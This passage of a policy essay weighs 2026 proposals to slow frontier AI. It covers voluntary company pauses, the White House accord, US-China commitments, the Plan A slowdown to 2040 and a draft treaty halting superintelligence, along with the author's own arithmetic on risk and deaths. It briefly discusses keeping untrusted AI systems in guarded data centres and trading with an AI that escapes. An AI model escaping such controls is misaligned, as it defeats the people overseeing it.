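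Amodei also wanted relief from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors and could prevent companies from coordinating a slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption or new legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". A company can indeed admit evaluators or improve its monitoring on its own. But if a delay of a year or two requires rivals to agree on a pace, antitrust law could still prevent it.

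Some people, including the investor David Sacks, questioned the motives behind the essay. A slowdown could protect leading companies from new competitors, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that do this. The suspicion is reasonable, but we can't judge from motives alone whether the delay would make people safer. Even if five equal firms each had selfish reasons for wanting a rule that binds them all, the public could still benefit from it.

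Employees of AI companies also wrote a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, though they can't commit their employers to anything. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic in September after warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. Jon Benton, who had recently left Anthropic, also said that AI companies were underinvesting in safety.

### What governments have conceded

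On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is confusing because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the president has ordered federal agencies to do the same. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord is one page long and entirely voluntary.

The signatories promised controls to keep models from hacking other systems or helping people make biological or chemical weapons. They also promised an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board to act on what the auditor finds. There is no formal way to enforce any of this. President Trump called it "morally binding", as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes.

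The companies have since accepted some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that they would hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees should also meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may start a month before there are minimum standards to check the controls against. The accord could still do some good, since a board that ignores a written warning takes a legal and political risk. But a company could keep every promise in it while training new models as fast as before.

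Trump has ruled out much more than this. In November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed any global regulation of AI, or anything else that might control it or hold it back. He added that people should be careful about its bad side (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*).

China's president, Xi Jinping, sounded more interested in cooperation. He urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and, according to the Chinese state news agency, said that AI should remain under human control. But one would also expect this from a country that is behind. China was less likely to win the race, so it gives up less if both sides slow down.

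The US and China have agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. They also expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision made with AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

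Of these commitments, the military promise comes closest to a mutual sacrifice, because a weapon that waits for a human decision may lose to one that doesn't. The promise is hard to check, since a country could change its weapons' software without outsiders noticing. Bessent described the agreement in a television interview, so its exact terms are unclear.

None of this slows AI development. Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, so the American government is still trying to keep its lead. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem between them "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That assurance depends on both men staying in power, so it gives little reason to expect an agreement to last for ten years.

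| Party | What it gave up | For how long | Did it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks | No |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | No |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments | Several weeks | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release | Past its October date | No |
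| Anthropic and OpenAI | Some secrecy towards outside evaluators | Ongoing | No, though OpenAI followed Anthropic |
| Six signatories of the accord | Some independence from auditors | Ongoing, but voluntary | They made the same promises together |
| United States and China | Some secrecy about serious incidents, and some military use of AI | No stated end | Yes |

*Concessions made in 2026.*

### A slowdown until 2040

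The US-China agreement that Kokotajlo's group proposes in *AI 2040: Plan A* would require much larger sacrifices. It would delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which announces the plan, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while every other government behaves realistically, including by trying to cheat.

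Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by someone who helped write the plan, explains how it would work. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would also track down existing chips through sales records and the heavy electricity use of large data centres. All the chips would go into secure data centres that both sides could inspect.

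AI would keep improving, but the two countries would limit how capable it could be and raise that limit together, as fast as they safely could. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the most brilliant people and have very large numbers of AI systems at that level work on making superintelligence safe. The systems would stay in guarded data centres because nobody would yet know whether to trust them.

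Kokotajlo's group expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. It estimates that a country that hid the rest would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage with them, which is one reason the group would not wait much longer than 2040. Better chips and algorithms would also make secret projects easier over time, and the agreement might collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, although the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons survived for decades. According to the blog post, other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, also build up during a long delay.

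#### What each side would gain and lose

The plan would enforce a tie between the United States and China in the AI race. According to the plan, China could accept this because it is currently losing and shares many of the same worries about AI. The United States would have to give up its lead, which is a much larger sacrifice. The plan deals with that partly by assuming a wise American president.

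How wise the president would need to be depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose the tie gives each side half of the future and both have linear values. If an agreement cuts the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 15%, roughly as Kokotajlo's estimates imply, the United States should prefer the tie unless its chance of winning the race is above 85%. If an agreement cuts the risk only from 10% to 5%, the United States should reject the tie if its chance of winning is above about 53% (own arithmetic). By these standards, a president who is confident of winning and thinks the danger is modest should reject the plan.

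The delay would also harm people less than its length suggests. The paper forecasts that AI at the level of human geniuses will cure many diseases by the mid-2030s and make the economy more than double in some years. Governments would pay everyone an annual dividend, rising from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. About 4% of people now alive would die waiting if the most important medical advances arrived five years late, compared with 7% if they arrived ten years late. Someone who cares only about people now alive and puts the risk at 10% should therefore accept the plan if it lowers the risk to about 6.5% with a five-year wait, or to about 3% with a ten-year wait (own arithmetic).

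The bargain relies on these forecasts of extraordinary growth. The blog post argues that there will be enough new wealth to satisfy everybody, including people who want faster progress. If growth were ordinary, the plan would have much less to offer them. The author accepts this, and says the argument doesn't matter much if AI is only going to produce a few impressive inventions in the 2040s.

Fast growth also creates a new reason to break the agreement. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. The plan would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all sides monitor. Each country would give up some control over its own economy as well as its AI companies.

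#### Who gets the galaxies?

Plan A covers the division of space, but not in its main text, for fear that officials in Washington would find it too strange. The blog post mentions an auction to decide who gets how many galaxies, and refers readers to an epilogue and a supplement on space for the details.

An auction would let each party bid for what it cares about most, which should help people with different values to trade. But a country, company or family that became extremely rich during the 2030s could buy far more than everyone else, unless the rules gave everyone similar budgets. The plan also postpones the division until after superintelligence exists. Moorhouse pointed out that parties have less reason to share once they know they are strong. Keeping the two countries equally powerful until then would help, because neither would be sure of taking everything.

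The plan also gives AI systems some control. Once people are very confident that the systems share their aims, perhaps around 2040, governments would hand the systems the most dangerous powers, such as control of nuclear weapons. People would still decide ordinary policy. If an AI escaped before then, the plan would allow trading with it instead of treating it purely as an enemy.

#### Would politicians do it?

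A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement praises the plan but questions its politics. The reader argues that the plan needs political leaders to believe by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that any AI policy must also be a China policy. The reader says most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, and American foreign policy often isn't very consistent even when China is plainly the main concern.

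The reader also asks why the government wouldn't take over the AI companies. The public dislikes them, there are legal precedents, and candidates competing to sound tough on AI might find a takeover hard to resist. If a president believed that superintelligence was close and extremely dangerous, it would be odd for them to leave it in private hands while negotiating with China.

This is a serious gap because it changes who has to be compensated. In Plan A, existing companies keep training models and selling them under supervision, so they have something to gain from the agreement. If they expected the government to seize their work, they might fight the agreement from the beginning.

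### A halt with no end date

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone, wants a complete halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The halt would last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they say could take decades.

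The treaty measures the size of a training run by the number of basic calculations it uses. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ calculations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 advanced chips (Nvidia's H100), which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI systems, and the treaty would make exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

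The treaty would also ban research that makes AI more capable or the rules harder to enforce, because limits on computing power wouldn't be enough if researchers kept finding ways to build better AI with less of it. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor it through interviews and whistleblowers. If a country outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with sanctions and visa bans, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

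The restrictions would end only under demanding conditions, such as a field of safety research with years of success, agreement among experts that its methods work, and strong protection against misuse.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because governments already demand strict precautions against far less likely and less harmful dangers, such as those in the nuclear industry. This argument is easy to defend on an impersonal view, but much harder for someone who cares only about people now alive. At the current death rate, about 14% of those people would die during a 20-year halt. If superintelligence would otherwise have kept them alive, even a halt that completely removed a 10% risk of extinction would lose more of their lives than it saved (own arithmetic). Someone who cares only about people now alive should therefore prefer Plan A or something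 shorter, unless they share the institute's much higher estimate of the danger.

Scher and colleagues also point out that people might support a halt for other reasons, such as fear of mass unemployment or of war.

### From weeks to decades

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, which is about 3% of two years and less than 1% of the ten years in Plan A (own arithmetic). OpenAI could also end each pause whenever it liked and didn't have to let a rival catch up, whereas Plan A would require the United States to allow foreign inspectors inside American data centres and deliberately give up its lead. The draft treaty would also end some people's careers and possibly whole companies' business plans.

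Even Amodei's much smaller request may need an international agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China that didn't bind other countries would probably gain a couple of years. If these estimates are right, American companies can't safely take an extra year or two just by agreeing among themselves. They would need China to agree too, but the US president has just rejected any international rule that could hold AI back.

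Within two months, the summer's hacking incidents had led rival company leaders to call publicly for a slower pace and a government opposed to regulation to ask for audits. *Introducing Plan A* cites Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens in a crisis and depends on which plans are ready by then. A much worse incident might make larger sacrifices possible, but it might also make each government more determined to be the first to control the technology.

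Governments could start some of the preparation before a crisis. Plan A relies on equipment for monitoring data centres that would take one or two years to get ready, and the draft treaty needs a way to find existing chips. A government that isn't willing to slow down today could pay for both without giving up any of its lead. Without them, two governments that suddenly wanted a slowdown might have to rely on each other's word for the first year or two.
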